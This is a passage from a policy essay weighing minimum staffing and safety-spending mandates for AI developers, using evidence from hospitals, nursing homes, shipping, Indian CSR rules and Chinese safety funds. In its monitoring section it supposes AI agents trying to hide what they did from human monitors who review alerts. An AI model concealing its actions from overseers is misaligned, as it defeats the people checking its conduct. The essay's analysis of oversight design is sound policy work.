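Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Cook and colleagues found the usual pattern in their data from before the law, when failure to rescue was about 0.3 percentage points higher for each additional patient per nurse. At that rate, the new nurses at the 53 worst-staffed hospitals should have reduced failure to rescue by an extra 0.7 points. Those hospitals improved no more than the rest, which suggests that some of the advantage of well-staffed hospitals comes from other things they do well.

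However, the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as 0.7 points, because the average for those 53 hospitals in 2005–2006 has a standard error of 0.8 points. Its result is better read as evidence against a large effect than as proof that the ratios had no effect.

The Queensland study is stronger in one respect, because it follows hospitals over time and compares those covered by the law with others that weren't. But the government didn't choose the 27 covered hospitals at random, and data from only two points in time can't show whether the two groups were already on different trends. Only about three in ten nurses answered the surveys, and their answers gave reliable staffing figures for 36 of the 55 hospitals.

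The size of the Queensland result is also a little suspicious. The odds of death fell by about 17% relative to the comparison hospitals. McHugh and colleagues estimate that one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds by 7%, so staffing would have had to improve by about two and a half patients per nurse to explain the whole drop. That would be a very large improvement, so something else probably contributed.

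How hospitals complied also matters. In *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, Raja (2023) compares California hospitals that started below the required ratio with those that started above it. Those that started below it gave each patient 58 more minutes of nursing a day, but relied more on younger nurses and nurses with a lower licence. These hospitals also closed an average of 16 beds, or 14% of their capacity.

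Raja found that heart attack patients at these hospitals went home 5% sooner and were no more likely to return within 30 days, so the care had probably improved. The effect grew from 2.6% in the first year, too small to distinguish from chance, to 6.9% after three years. New nurses get better with experience, and Cook and colleagues' data stopped in 2006.

Deaths in hospital did not change. Raja points out that patients are far more likely to die in intensive care, where California had required one nurse for every two patients since the 1970s. Deaths may therefore be a poor measure of the effect of better staffing on ordinary wards.

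The evidence that nurse staffing levels affect patient safety is stronger than the evidence that staffing laws improve it. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covers 626,313 admissions at four English hospital groups. For each of the first five days that a ward had fewer registered nurses than its own average, a patient's risk of death rose by about 8%. Comparing a ward with its own average largely removes the bias that arises because good hospitals hire more nurses, but short-staffed days can also be riskier for other reasons.

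A minimum nurse-to-patient ratio therefore probably saves some lives where wards were badly short of nurses, but fewer than Aiken and colleagues' comparison of states implies. Even this conclusion required data on hundreds of thousands of patients. A study of five AI developers couldn't detect an effect of this size, so a government that imposed a minimum staffing rule on them might never learn from accident figures whether the rule had worked.

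### Cheaper staff in nursing homes

American nursing home rules usually set a minimum number of hours of care per resident per day, and many count an hour from an aide with a few months' training the same as an hour from a registered nurse. Suppose a home is 20 hours a day short of the minimum. If aides cost $20 an hour and registered nurses $50, the home can comply for $400 a day with aides or $1,000 with nurses. It could also dismiss a laundry worker and have the aides wash the sheets. The recorded hours of care would stay the same, but the aides would spend less time with residents.

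In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, Chen and Grabowski (2014) found that minimum standards in California and Ohio raised total nursing hours by 5% on average, but nurses provided a smaller share of those hours and the homes cut support staff. Even so, inspectors recorded fewer severe failings, and some health conditions that need intensive nursing became less common. The benefits of the extra hours apparently outweighed the harm from the cuts.

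Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, used a method similar to Cook and colleagues' but found less encouraging results. Nursing homes that started furthest below the minimum had to hire the most, so their residents should have benefited the most. The rule raised aides' hours by 10% on average and by up to 30% at some homes, but Matsudaira found no improvement in patients' health or in the homes' overall quality.

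A more recent increase also had little effect. In 2018 California raised its minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours and required 2.4 of those hours to come from certified aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared the state with its neighbours and found that total nursing hours rose by 4.8%. Of 13 quality measures, one improved at the usual 5% significance level and two more at the looser 10% level, where chance alone would produce one or two results. A year later, about 30% of homes still fell short of the minimum for aides.

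In 2022, Florida instead cut its minimum for aides from 2.5 hours to 2. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) reports that aides' time fell from 2.55 hours in April 2021 to 2.33 in October 2022, while emergency visits and hospital stays increased. The old minimum had evidently kept staffing higher at some homes. However, Peterson and Jester describe no comparison with other states, and the pandemic could explain some of the change in both staffing and health.

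A March 2026 study by Rachel Werner and colleagues found little evidence for the nursing home industry's long-standing warning that staffing minimums force homes to close. It covered nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states over 14 years. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, state minimums raised labour costs by about $273,000 a year per home, but revenue after the usual deductions rose by about $546,000. Werner can't fully explain the extra revenue. States may have raised what they pay for care, for example, in which case taxpayers covered the cost.

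An AI developer could make the same substitutions as a nursing home. It could meet a minimum for "safety researchers" by hiring the cheapest people who qualify, and spend less on staff the minimum doesn't cover, such as the engineers who keep the researchers' experiments running. A rule could set a separate minimum for senior staff and count the supporting engineers as part of the team. That would be harder for the company to get around, but each added category would need its own definition, which could be disputed.

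### Staffing when inspectors visit

Nursing homes also show that occasional checks can overstate usual staffing. The federal government used to rely on figures that homes reported for a short period around their yearly inspection. Since 2016 it has collected daily figures from payroll records, and these are lower. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski studied a year of the payroll data from more than 15,000 homes and found that staffing rose around inspections and returned to normal when the inspectors left, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019).

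More than half of the nursing homes met the staffing level the government expected for their residents on fewer than one day in five. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) reports that total staffing was about 17% lower at weekends and that registered nurses' hours were 38% lower. A weekly average would hide much of this difference.

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured the response to inspections more precisely. On the peak day, a home's nurses together worked 10.2 more hours than usual and its aides 6.6 more, roughly one extra shift for each group. Homes also admitted 9% fewer new residents that day and temporarily sent more residents elsewhere, mostly to hospital. Both steps raise the ratio of staff to residents without any hiring. Staffing returned to normal, or slightly below, the day after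 the inspection ended.

The government could still learn something from inspections. Chen and Dillender estimate that residents who went to a home with an above-average inspection rating were 5.2% less likely to die within 90 days. All the homes could prepare for the visit, but the better ones generally still got higher ratings. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise use audits to learn which company is weakest, even if every company had prepared for them, as long as it didn't assume that the staffing it saw during the audits was typical.

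Nursing homes respond to the specific figure the government measures. In 2018, the government began giving its lowest staffing rating to any home that reported seven or more days in a quarter with no registered nurse. HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, found that 27% fewer homes reported such days afterwards. But 7% more homes reported days with some registered nurse time but less than the required eight hours. Presumably, some homes found it cheapest to bring in a nurse for part of a day.

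If a law penalised a developer only for hours with nobody watching its agents, the developer could keep one tired person at a screen all night. The sample covenant for the $2 billion loan avoids this by requiring two people on duty and counting every hour with fewer. A developer short of monitors just before a count could also run fewer agents, as nursing homes admit fewer residents. Unlike turning away residents, running fewer agents would make the company safer, provided that it didn't restart them once the auditor left.

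### When the minimum is too small for the work

Merchant ships have minimum safe crew sizes too, which each ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, sets. Owners can choose where to register their ships, so a country that requires larger crews than others do risks losing business. International rules also set minimum hours of rest for seafarers and require records of the rest they get.

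A ship with too few crew can't do all its work and also give everyone the required rest. *A Culture of Adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, World Maritime University, 2020) reports that seafarers then tend to alter their records of work and rest hours. According to Nautilus Federation's *Systemic failures in work and rest hours regulations putting lives at risk* (2020), more than 85% of the participants who weren't seafarers knew about false records, and the researchers blamed crews that were too small. Lloyd's List's *‘Systemic failures’ of safe manning rules drive seafarers to falsify work* adds that inspectors rarely check whether the records are accurate.

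The report drew on interviews, focus groups and case studies, as Fields explains in *Adjustment of seafarers' records is a widespread problem*, so it is good evidence that people in the industry know about the practice, but it can't establish what share of records are false. Twenty seafarers interviewed for *Ship first* by Baumler, Bhatia and Kitada (2021) gave a similar explanation, pointing to the imbalance between workload and crew size.

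The *NCL Salten* ran aground beside a house in Trondheim, Norway, after its second officer fell asleep on watch. The ship had called at three ports in the previous 24 hours. Helen Sampson, who directs a research centre on seafarers, says in Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* that crews can be short of rest even when a ship follows the rules.

An AI developer could end up in the same position within months. Suppose a law requires two monitors on duty, and each can properly review 40 alerts in a shift. If the company's agents produce 80 alerts per shift, the monitors can review them all. If the company adds agents and the total rises to 200, the monitors must either leave 120 unread or approve alerts they have barely looked at. The company would still meet the staffing requirement, and its records might show that every alert was reviewed.

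Legislators rarely update minimum staffing numbers. The economists Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found that only nine American states changed their ratios of child care staff to children over ten years. That may do little harm in child care, since looking after eight toddlers takes about as much work as it did ten years ago. In AI, a fixed number of monitors could be far too low by the time the law took effect. The law should instead set a ratio of monitors to alerts, or require the company to recalculate the number each quarter.

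### Where a floor could help AI safety

Minimum staffing rules worked best where staff had a known task and regulators could see why more people would reduce harm. Monitoring agents comes closest to this. In the example above, a third monitor would read 40 alerts that nobody reads now, and five monitors would clear all 200, so a sixth would add little. Keeping five on duty around the clock takes about 25 staff, at the same ratio as ten staff for two on duty.

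Even for staff who monitor AI agents, the link between staffing and harm is only plausible, because nobody appears to have measured whether developers with more monitors have fewer incidents. A monitor may read an alert and not recognise the danger, especially if the agent is trying to hide what it did. An automatic system that removed 90% of false alarms might do more good than doubling the staff. A required minimum number of monitors would therefore work better alongside surprise drills.

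The work of testing a model before release is partly predictable. Experienced testers can say how long it takes to check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and a team with too few biologists will run fewer checks. But testers also have to look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and no staffing formula covers that. Security is more like nursing, because people know much of what it takes to protect computers, although attackers keep improving.

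The case for a minimum staffing rule is weakest for alignment research. When a hospital ward is short of nurses, managers can list the medicines that patients received late, but nobody can list the discoveries that an understaffed alignment team failed to make. Doubling the team might double its progress, or the new researchers might spend a year on ideas that lead nowhere. A legislature could still decide that more attempts are better, but the hospital studies would give that decision little support.

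Cook and colleagues think more nurses may improve safety only alongside other things, such as good equipment or management. Adding ten researchers to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was already short of chips, would have left each person with even less compute.

Frequent measurement is the easiest condition to meet, because payroll and shift records cover every day of the year. These records come close to measuring the work of monitors, but they show only that researchers came to the office.

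### Where the people would come from

A minimum staffing rule can increase the number of qualified people at the companies it covers without increasing the total number of qualified people. After California's minimum nurse-to-patient ratios took effect, hospitals reported many more nurses per patient on the affected wards. But in data from two national surveys, *The labor market effects of California's minimum nurse staffing law* (2013) found no increase in the total number of registered nurses at California hospitals or in their hours. Hospitals may have moved nurses from other departments or recorded existing staff differently.

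Raja's evidence suggests the opposite. Licensing records show a large increase in nurses entering the California labour market around that time, some newly qualified in the state and others licensed elsewhere. Surveys of hospital nurses may have been too small to detect this increase. If Raja is right, the ratios did attract nurses, but some of them left other states that also needed them.

The pool of AI safety workers is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on related work such as policy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The later analysis used a different method that gave higher figures for earlier years, so the field probably grew more slowly than these totals suggest.

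A high minimum could quickly use up the supply of technical safety specialists. If a law required them to make up 10% of all staff at frontier developers, Anthropic alone would need 530 at its September 2026 size, almost as many as worked in the whole technical safety field a year earlier. The field has grown since then, and many more people would qualify if the law also counted security staff. But a high minimum for alignment researchers would still leave a few rich companies competing for the same few hundred people.

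Frontier developers could outbid almost everyone else for safety staff. If they recruited ten people from the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, the unit would lose about a quarter of its staff, while a company that needed 530 would gain little. The companies would have more safety staff, but the AI Office would be less able to judge whether those staff were any good.

Hiring safety researchers away from universities could gradually reduce the supply of new ones. A professor who supervises five doctoral students is training researchers whom companies will want to hire in a few years, so a company that hires the professor to meet its staffing minimum now may make later minimums harder to meet. University researchers can also publish results that embarrass a developer more easily than the developer's own employees can.

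Developers can also move their own engineers into safety work. In November 2026, Anthropic began moving more than 100 employees into such work, a number equal to about a sixth of the technical safety field in 2025. People who build large AI systems already know how those systems work, so many could probably learn to monitor or secure them within months. Training them as alignment researchers would take longer, and some would never be good at it. A minimum for monitoring and security staff is therefore much less likely to draw people away from universities and regulators than a minimum for research staff.

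The law could also give companies time to prepare. California's hospitals had more than four years from the law's passage until the staffing ratios took effect, and about a year and a half from when the state announced the final numbers. Four years is too long for AI, but a minimum that rose in steps over 18 months would let companies train some of their own engineers before they had to compete for outsiders. The requirement for monitoring staff could come first, since they are easier to train.

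To discourage companies from hiring staff away from regulators and independent evaluators, a law could exclude anyone hired from them in the previous year from the count toward the staffing minimum, while leaving people free to change jobs. Extending this rule to universities would be a mistake, because it would discourage companies from hiring new graduates, who are the main way the field grows. It would be better to let companies meet a small part of the minimum by paying for doctoral places in AI safety, with the university choosing the students.

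## How companies respond when a share of spending is mandated

A developer that can't hire enough qualified people will fail to meet a minimum staffing requirement. A minimum spending requirement is easier to meet because a company can always find something to buy. For example, a developer that still has to use a week's worth of safety compute at the end of March can rerun last month's tests.

Economic theory predicts three responses to a required share. A company that spends more than the minimum may cut back to it. One that spends less may reach it by buying things of little value or relabelling other spending. Any company may neglect safety work that the rule doesn't count. Governments have imposed required shares on large Indian companies, American health insurers and dangerous industries in China. These rules are the closest precedents for Becker's bill and the one-third proposal, although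 none of the businesses they cover is much like one that trains AI models.

### When the minimum becomes the target

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which includes education, health care and the arts. The rule covers any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees (about $77 million at the exchange rate of the time), yearly sales of at least 10 billion rupees (about $154 million) or a yearly net profit of at least 50 million rupees (about $770,000). When the rule took effect in April 2014, a company could spend less if its board explained why.

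The clearest evidence on how companies responded comes from *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016; journal version 2018). Before the rule, most companies didn't have to disclose CSR spending, but India's stock-market regulator already required the 100 largest to do so. This let Dharmapala and Khanna compare spending at 55 of them in the year before the rule and the first year under it.

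| Spending before the rule | Companies | Average share of profit | Total, in billions of rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% to 1.5% | 14.1 to 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% to 2.2% | 16.4 to 13.0 |

Total spending rose by 16%. But the ten most generous companies, which had provided more than half of the original total, cut their spending, and this offset 40% of the increase at the other 45.

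Ten companies are a small sample, and unusually high spending often falls back towards the average without any law. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because companies that started between 1% and 2% increased their spending even though the average was only 1.15%, and many companies clustered around 2% in the first year under the rule.

Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that companies that had spent voluntarily before the rule cut back afterwards. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), a summary of their research, reports that the high spenders cut their spending by 33% and that total CSR spending fell. The fall in the total conflicts with the increase among the 55 large companies, perhaps partly because Dharmapala and Khanna's data stop after the rule's first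 year.

The rule did persuade many companies to start spending on CSR. In a larger sample of nearly 4,000 companies, the share with any CSR spending rose about 33 percentage points more among companies the rule covered than among the rest. Dharmapala and Khanna had to treat missing figures as zero, so some of these companies may just have started to report what they already spent.

Many companies also used the option to explain a shortfall. Of 53 large companies with usable reports, only about a third spent the full 2%, and nearly all the others gave reasons, such as having too little time to find worthy causes. An AI developer that underspent on safety could just as easily report that it had too little time to find good safety researchers.

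Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generous companies cut back because the rule made generosity less impressive. A company that spent 4% used to stand out from competitors that spent nothing. Once those competitors spend 2%, it might need to spend 8% to stand out as much, and may decide this isn't worth the money. The 2% figure may also have changed what managers considered normal. One Indian executive, quoted by Columbia Business School, said boards now ask "does it count as CSR and does it meet the legal requirements".

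The same could happen to a frontier developer that advertises its concern for safety. Suppose it devotes 20% of its research compute to safety and a new law requires 15%. Its competitors move up to 15%, its 20% attracts less attention, and investors ask why it does more than the law requires. Dropping to 15% would cut its safety compute by a quarter. That cut could outweigh the gains at other developers if it also trains the most capable models. Still, safety research helps a developer avoid accidents with its products, so it has more reason to keep funding that research than an Indian company has to keep funding a school.

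A legislature could forbid any company above the minimum to reduce the share it spends on safety. But, as with a protected safety team, companies might avoid increases they couldn't reverse. A developer that would have tried 20% for a year might stay at 15%.

A softer version would let the share fall by at most two percentage points a year. The developer at 20% would then need three years to reach 15%, which would give the regulator time to object. Either version should measure reductions from a date before the bill became public. Otherwise, companies could cut their spending while the legislature debated it.

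### Spending to reach the ratio

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires American health insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical claims and certain other health costs. This requirement is often called the 80/20 rule because the minimum for policies sold to individuals is 80%. Congress meant it to make insurance cheaper.

Suppose an insurer must spend at least 80% of its premiums on claims, but it collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims. It could comply by cutting the premium to $87.50, which would leave $17.50 for running costs and profit. It would have more left, $20, if it kept charging $100 and let claims rise to $80.

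The rule also discourages insurers from reducing medical costs, as the blog Healthcare Economist (2023) explains. Without the rule, an insurer that negotiated a dollar off a hospital bill could keep the dollar, but an insurer exactly at the 80% limit would have to reduce its premiums by $1.25. That would leave it 25 cents worse off, even before paying its negotiators.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, used data from 2005 to 2013 to study how insurers responded to a rule setting the minimum share of premiums they must spend on claims. Insurers below the minimum closed the gap almost entirely by paying more in claims. Claims rose by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, and premiums didn't change.

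The extra money wasn't necessarily wasted. Marone says in an American Economic Association article that some of it probably reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs. The 80% rule can't explain everything that happened to claims. Zhao notes that the average ratio in the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016, far above the minimum.

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be running experiments that use a lot of compute but from which it learns very little. Under a 10% floor on research compute, a developer can use nine chips for other research for every chip it assigns to safety. If it wants 9,000 more chips for capability research, it must also run safety work on 1,000 more. Unless the law prevents it, the developer could meet this requirement by repeating an old test a thousand times.

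This temptation is weaker for a developer than for an insurer in one respect. An insurer can gain from rising costs because higher claims let it charge higher premiums. A developer earns nothing directly from safety compute, so it has no reason to run useless experiments beyond what the floor requires.

### A list of eligible work and a review of its quality

A law could reduce this waste by listing the work that counts. India's list is very broad, and some companies seem to have used it to buy publicity. Dharmapala and Khanna found that companies became less likely to advertise once the rule covered them, which suggests that some replaced advertising with CSR. Rajgopal and Tantri found that companies that had spent heavily on CSR before the rule advertised more after it, possibly to replace the good publicity that voluntary CSR had brought them.

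In November 2026 India's government proposed to stop counting one-off events and most gifts of a company's own products as mandatory corporate social responsibility (CSR) spending. According to The Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments To The CSR Framework* (2026), these exclusions mostly turn existing guidance into formal rules. In Business Standard's *MCA seeks to broaden scope of CSR spending*, Amit Agarwal of the accounting firm Nangia & Co says that giving away products "has often worked more as brand promotion than as social responsibility".

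A list for AI could exclude repeat tests of an unchanged model and free access to the company's own chatbot. However, India took more than a decade to draft similar exclusions, even for activities as familiar as giving away products. A useful new kind of safety research might not count until officials added it to the list, which would give companies a reason to keep funding older kinds. The Indian draft tries to avoid this problem by telling readers to interpret the list liberally, which helps new projects qualify but also makes weak ones easier to defend.

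Reviewing the quality of the work addresses the waste more directly. India currently requires companies that must spend at least 100 million rupees a year on CSR to assess the impact of their larger projects. The November draft would make these assessments voluntary and let companies count the cost as CSR, up to 2% of their CSR spending or 5 million rupees, whichever is higher.

An AI law could require similar reviews of the safety experiments that use the most compute. Paying the reviewers shouldn't be a problem. The earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute was $540 million for half a year, and 2% of that, about $11 million, would pay several reviewers very well. Finding reviewers would be harder, because qualified evaluators are scarce.

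Reviewers could also make researchers too cautious. Failed experiments can be valuable, but a company that had to show good results each quarter would avoid ambitious projects. Reviewers should therefore decide whether an experiment is worth trying before it starts. That would delay some research, so the law could let smaller experiments go ahead without prior review and have reviewers check a sample of them later.

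### Work that the floor doesn't count

A spending mandate could make a company worse at safety if it takes people away from work that is hard to measure, even with a perfect list of what counts as safety spending and excellent reviewers. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a stronger reward for the measured ones reduces effort on the rest. When the unmeasured work is important enough, the employer may do better with a weak reward for the measured work, or none.

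A spending floor can have the same effect, because the penalty for missing it makes the measured work more valuable to the company. Take an invented safety team with 100 hours of staff time a week. It spends *e* hours on experiments, which the company records, and *r* hours on reviewing whether models are ready for release, which nobody records. The team prevents this much harm each year, in millions of dollars:

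10√*e* + 10√*r*

A new law requires enough experiments to take up 80 hours.

| | Experiments | Release reviews | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50 hours | 50 hours | $141 million |
| The company moves staff from reviews | 80 hours | 20 hours | $134 million |
| The company hires more staff | 80 hours | 50 hours | $160 million |

The company records 60% more safety experiments whether it moves staff or hires them, but it becomes safer only if it hires. This result depends on the starting point. If the team had started with just 10 hours on experiments and 90 on reviews, it would have prevented about $126 million of harm, and moving staff would also have made the company safer.

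China's work-safety rules contain a gap of this kind. The finance and emergency management ministries issued the current version in November 2022 as *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法*, roughly "measures for setting aside and using companies' work-safety funds". Companies in twelve industries, including mining, construction, transport and weapons, must set money aside and use it only for safety.

The rates depend on the danger. An open-pit coal mine sets aside 5 yuan per tonne of coal, while an underground mine prone to sudden bursts of gas or rock sets aside 50. Builders set aside 1.5% to 3.5% of a project's cost. They must list the amount separately in their bids and can't reduce it to win the contract.

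The funds can pay for protective equipment, training, emergency drills, inspections, network security and rewards for workers who report hazards, but not for the wages or benefits of the company's own staff. A mine can use its fund to buy another gas detector but not to employ another safety inspector, even if it needs the inspector more. This restriction makes it hard to pass off ordinary wages as safety spending, but it would work badly for AI, where people do most of the monitoring and make all the decisions.

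A minimum safety share for AI developers that counted only research compute would have a similar gap. Security staff use few chips, and so do the people who decide whether to release a model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the lost revenue wouldn't have counted towards such a share. A developer under pressure to meet the minimum could raise its reported share by moving engineers from security to run more safety experiments.

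If security spending counted towards the same minimum as safety spending, companies might fill much of the required share with security work they would have done anyway to protect their trade secrets. A separate minimum for security would be better. Release decisions are hard to cover with a percentage of spending. A duty to provide adequate staff could cover them, but a supervisor would then have to judge what is adequate.

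Holmström and Milgrom's model also supports assigning measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. If the release reviewers don't work for the research team, its managers can't reassign them when the team needs more experiments. The company loses some flexibility, and the reviewers may learn less about current research. A lower required share of spending would also reduce the pressure to neglect other work, though it would demand less of the companies that do least.

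### When a company can't use the money well

A company sometimes must set aside more than it can usefully spend. The Chinese rules let it carry unspent money into the next year. If the fund grows to three times the previous year's required contribution, the company stops paying in until the balance falls. If the company uses less than 60% of the year's contribution, it must send the authorities a written explanation that its board or shareholders have considered. These rules are useful models for drafting a minimum spending requirement, but they aren't evidence that the money prevents accidents.

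Carrying money over gives a company time to find a good project, so it has less reason to waste the last of its budget in December. An AI developer could similarly owe the regulator any safety compute it hadn't used. But a few months matter more in AI than in coal mining. In Gan's model, it is better to do safety work early, so a developer that postponed a year's safety compute could do real harm even if it eventually used all of it. A law could limit the delay to one quarter.

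India doesn't let companies simply keep mandated money they haven't spent. If a project is still running, the company must move the money to a special account within 30 days of the end of the financial year and spend it within three years. Money for anything else must go to a government-listed fund within six months, according to a presentation by ICSI, India's professional body for company secretaries. A company that doesn't transfer the money faces a penalty of twice the amount owed or 10 million rupees, whichever is less. For a company that owes 1 billion rupees, the penalty is only 1% of the debt. An AI law would need a higher cap, or none.

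A spending mandate for AI developers could work much like the one-way account for safety budgets. A developer that was required to spend $100 million on safety but had good projects for only $70 million would pay the other $30 million into an independent fund for university researchers and outside evaluators.

The developer might still prefer to spend the money internally on an experiment that improves its products, so the fund works best alongside a review of quality. Outside researchers also can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, and there are too few of them to use billions of dollars well at short notice.

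A rich developer might treat paying into the fund as a fee for neglecting safety. The law could prevent this by capping these payments at a fifth of what a company owes, but a company without enough good projects would then have to waste money or break the law. Politicians may also want to choose who gets the fund's grants. China avoids that risk by barring outside bodies from collecting or managing companies' safety money, unless another law allows it.

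### The burden on smaller developers

Some of the cost of complying with a spending floor doesn't depend on a company's size. A developer has to classify its work, keep records and pay for audits, whether it must spend $1 million or $1 billion.

India's experience suggests these costs can be large compared with the required spending. A company that just reached the profit threshold had to spend only about $15,400 a year, but it also needed a CSR committee of three directors. When the government's plan became public in August 2010, the share prices of companies just above the threshold fell by about 2.6% to 3.3% relative to those just below it.

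If the spending brought a company no benefit, losing 2% of its profits every year should reduce its value by about 2%. Dharmapala and Khanna roughly estimate that compliance and disclosure account for about one percentage point of the fall. Their results are only marginally significant, but Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, found a larger average fall of 4.1%.

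India now plans to exempt more small companies from mandated spending. To ease the burden on companies with small profits, a bill would double the profit threshold to 100 million rupees, according to Financial Express' *Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill 2026 referred to JPC* (2026). The bill would also let the government change the threshold later without parliament's approval. The committee that examined the bill recommended removing that power, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* (2026). Parliament had not passed the bill by late November.

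A threshold exempts small companies, but it can also give them a reason to stay below it. Dharmapala and Khanna found somewhat more companies just below 50 million rupees in profit than just above it, but the pattern was too irregular to show that companies were avoiding the rule. A spending floor for AI developers could create a much stronger incentive. Suppose a law required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to spend 15% of their research budget on safety. A company with a $300 million research budget would not have to spend anything on safety at $499 million in revenue, but would have to spend $45 million at $500 million.

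China avoids such a jump for companies that make or store dangerous goods by applying a different rate to each band of revenue, as an income tax does. The rate falls from 4.5% on the first 10 million yuan to 0.2% on revenue above 1 billion yuan.

| Yearly revenue, in yuan | Amount set aside, in yuan | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 450,000 | 4.5% |
| 100 million | 2.5 million | 2.5% |
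| 1 billion | 7.4 million | 0.7% |
| 10 billion | 25.4 million | 0.3% |

Falling rates make sense if every chemical plant needs much the same alarms and fire equipment. For AI, they would put the heaviest burden on the companies least likely to train the most dangerous models. An AI law could use bands with rising rates, such as nothing on the first $500 million of research spending and 10% on the rest. A developer that spent $510 million would owe $1 million, and one that spent $5 billion would owe $450 million, or 9% of its budget. The law would have to count research spending across all of a developer's subsidiaries, or the developer could split into several companies and claim the exemption for each.

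A drafter shouldn't copy India's use of average profit as the base for required spending. A developer that made a loss could owe nothing, however dangerous its models were. A three-year average would also lag far behind a fast-growing company's current budget. If a developer's research budget doubled every year from $1 billion to $8 billion, a 15% floor based on the average of the first three years would require $350 million in the fourth, only 4.4% of that year's budget.

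Revenue alone is also a poor guide to danger. A revenue threshold would exempt a start-up that used its investors' money to train a very capable model before it sold anything. India's law covers a company that meets any one of its three tests, and an AI law could likewise cover any developer that exceeds a threshold for either revenue or compute spending. Some companies with few customers would then have to pay for safety out of their investors' money, but they could also afford to train a frontier model.

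## Who has the legal power and leverage to impose conditions?

A staffing minimum or spending floor binds a developer only if someone has the power to impose it. The table shows who had that power in December 2026, apart from the lenders and grant-makers discussed earlier.

| Route | United States | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress; no frontier AI law yet | Legislature and governor; SB 53 sets no resource minimum | European Parliament and member governments; the AI Act is in force | Parliament; no frontier AI law yet |
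| Agency rule | No agency with clear power over safety resources | None | The Commission, within the limits of the AI Act | None |
| Licence to train or release models | None | None | None, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None |
| Court order or settlement | Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department | Attorney general | The Commission, by formal decision | Regulators that enforce general consumer, competition and data law |
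| Something the company needs | Chip exports, government contracts | Approval of changes to charities such as OpenAI's parent | Access to the European market | Government contracts |

California would have had an agency for this purpose, the Board of Frontier Models, if Governor Newsom hadn't vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis. The attorney general can therefore enforce SB 53 but can't add a staffing rule to it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement and can't order the developers to do anything.

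### How the nursing home rule failed

Lawmakers who don't know the right number may prefer to let an agency choose it. The United States tried this with nursing homes.

In 1987 Congress set two staffing requirements for nursing homes that take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. A registered nurse must work at least eight consecutive hours a day, seven days a week, and the home must provide round-the-clock nursing that is "sufficient to meet the nursing needs" of its residents. The law also gave the health secretary broad authority to add requirements for residents' health and safety.

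For decades officials declined to use that authority to set further staffing minimums. *American Health Care Association v. Kennedy*, a Texas judgment reproduced on FindLaw, describes refusals in 1974, 1980, 2002 and 2016. Officials said that nursing homes varied too much, that there was too little evidence and, in 2016, that homes might staff only to the minimum. A 2023 government study found that higher staffing was associated with better care, but found no staffing level below which care suddenly became much worse.

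In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programmes, set minimum staffing levels anyway. Every nursing home would need a registered nurse on site 24 hours a day and 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. The health department estimated that homes would have to hire 12,000 registered nurses and more than 77,000 aides, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s HHS Withdraws Appeal in Nursing Home Staffing Rule Case* (2025).

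In April 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down both requirements. The judge reasoned that Congress had chosen eight hours and an agency can't replace eight with 24. On this reading, "at least" means that a home may do more than the minimum, but the agency can't demand more, because then a home could obey the statute and still break the law.

The judge struck down the minimum hours per resident for a different reason. Congress had tied staffing to residents' needs, but CMS applied its minimum regardless of how ill the residents were. The government argued that the two were compatible because a home with sicker residents would still have to exceed the minimum. The judge held that a minimum that ignores needs still contradicts the statute. This half of the ruling is more debatable, because a home could easily meet both the minimum and its duty to staff according to residents' needs.

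The judge did accept that agencies may "fill up the details" of a law. For example, Congress had required homes to run infection control programmes, so the agency could properly require a trained specialist to run them. It could probably also specify how a home must analyse its residents' needs.

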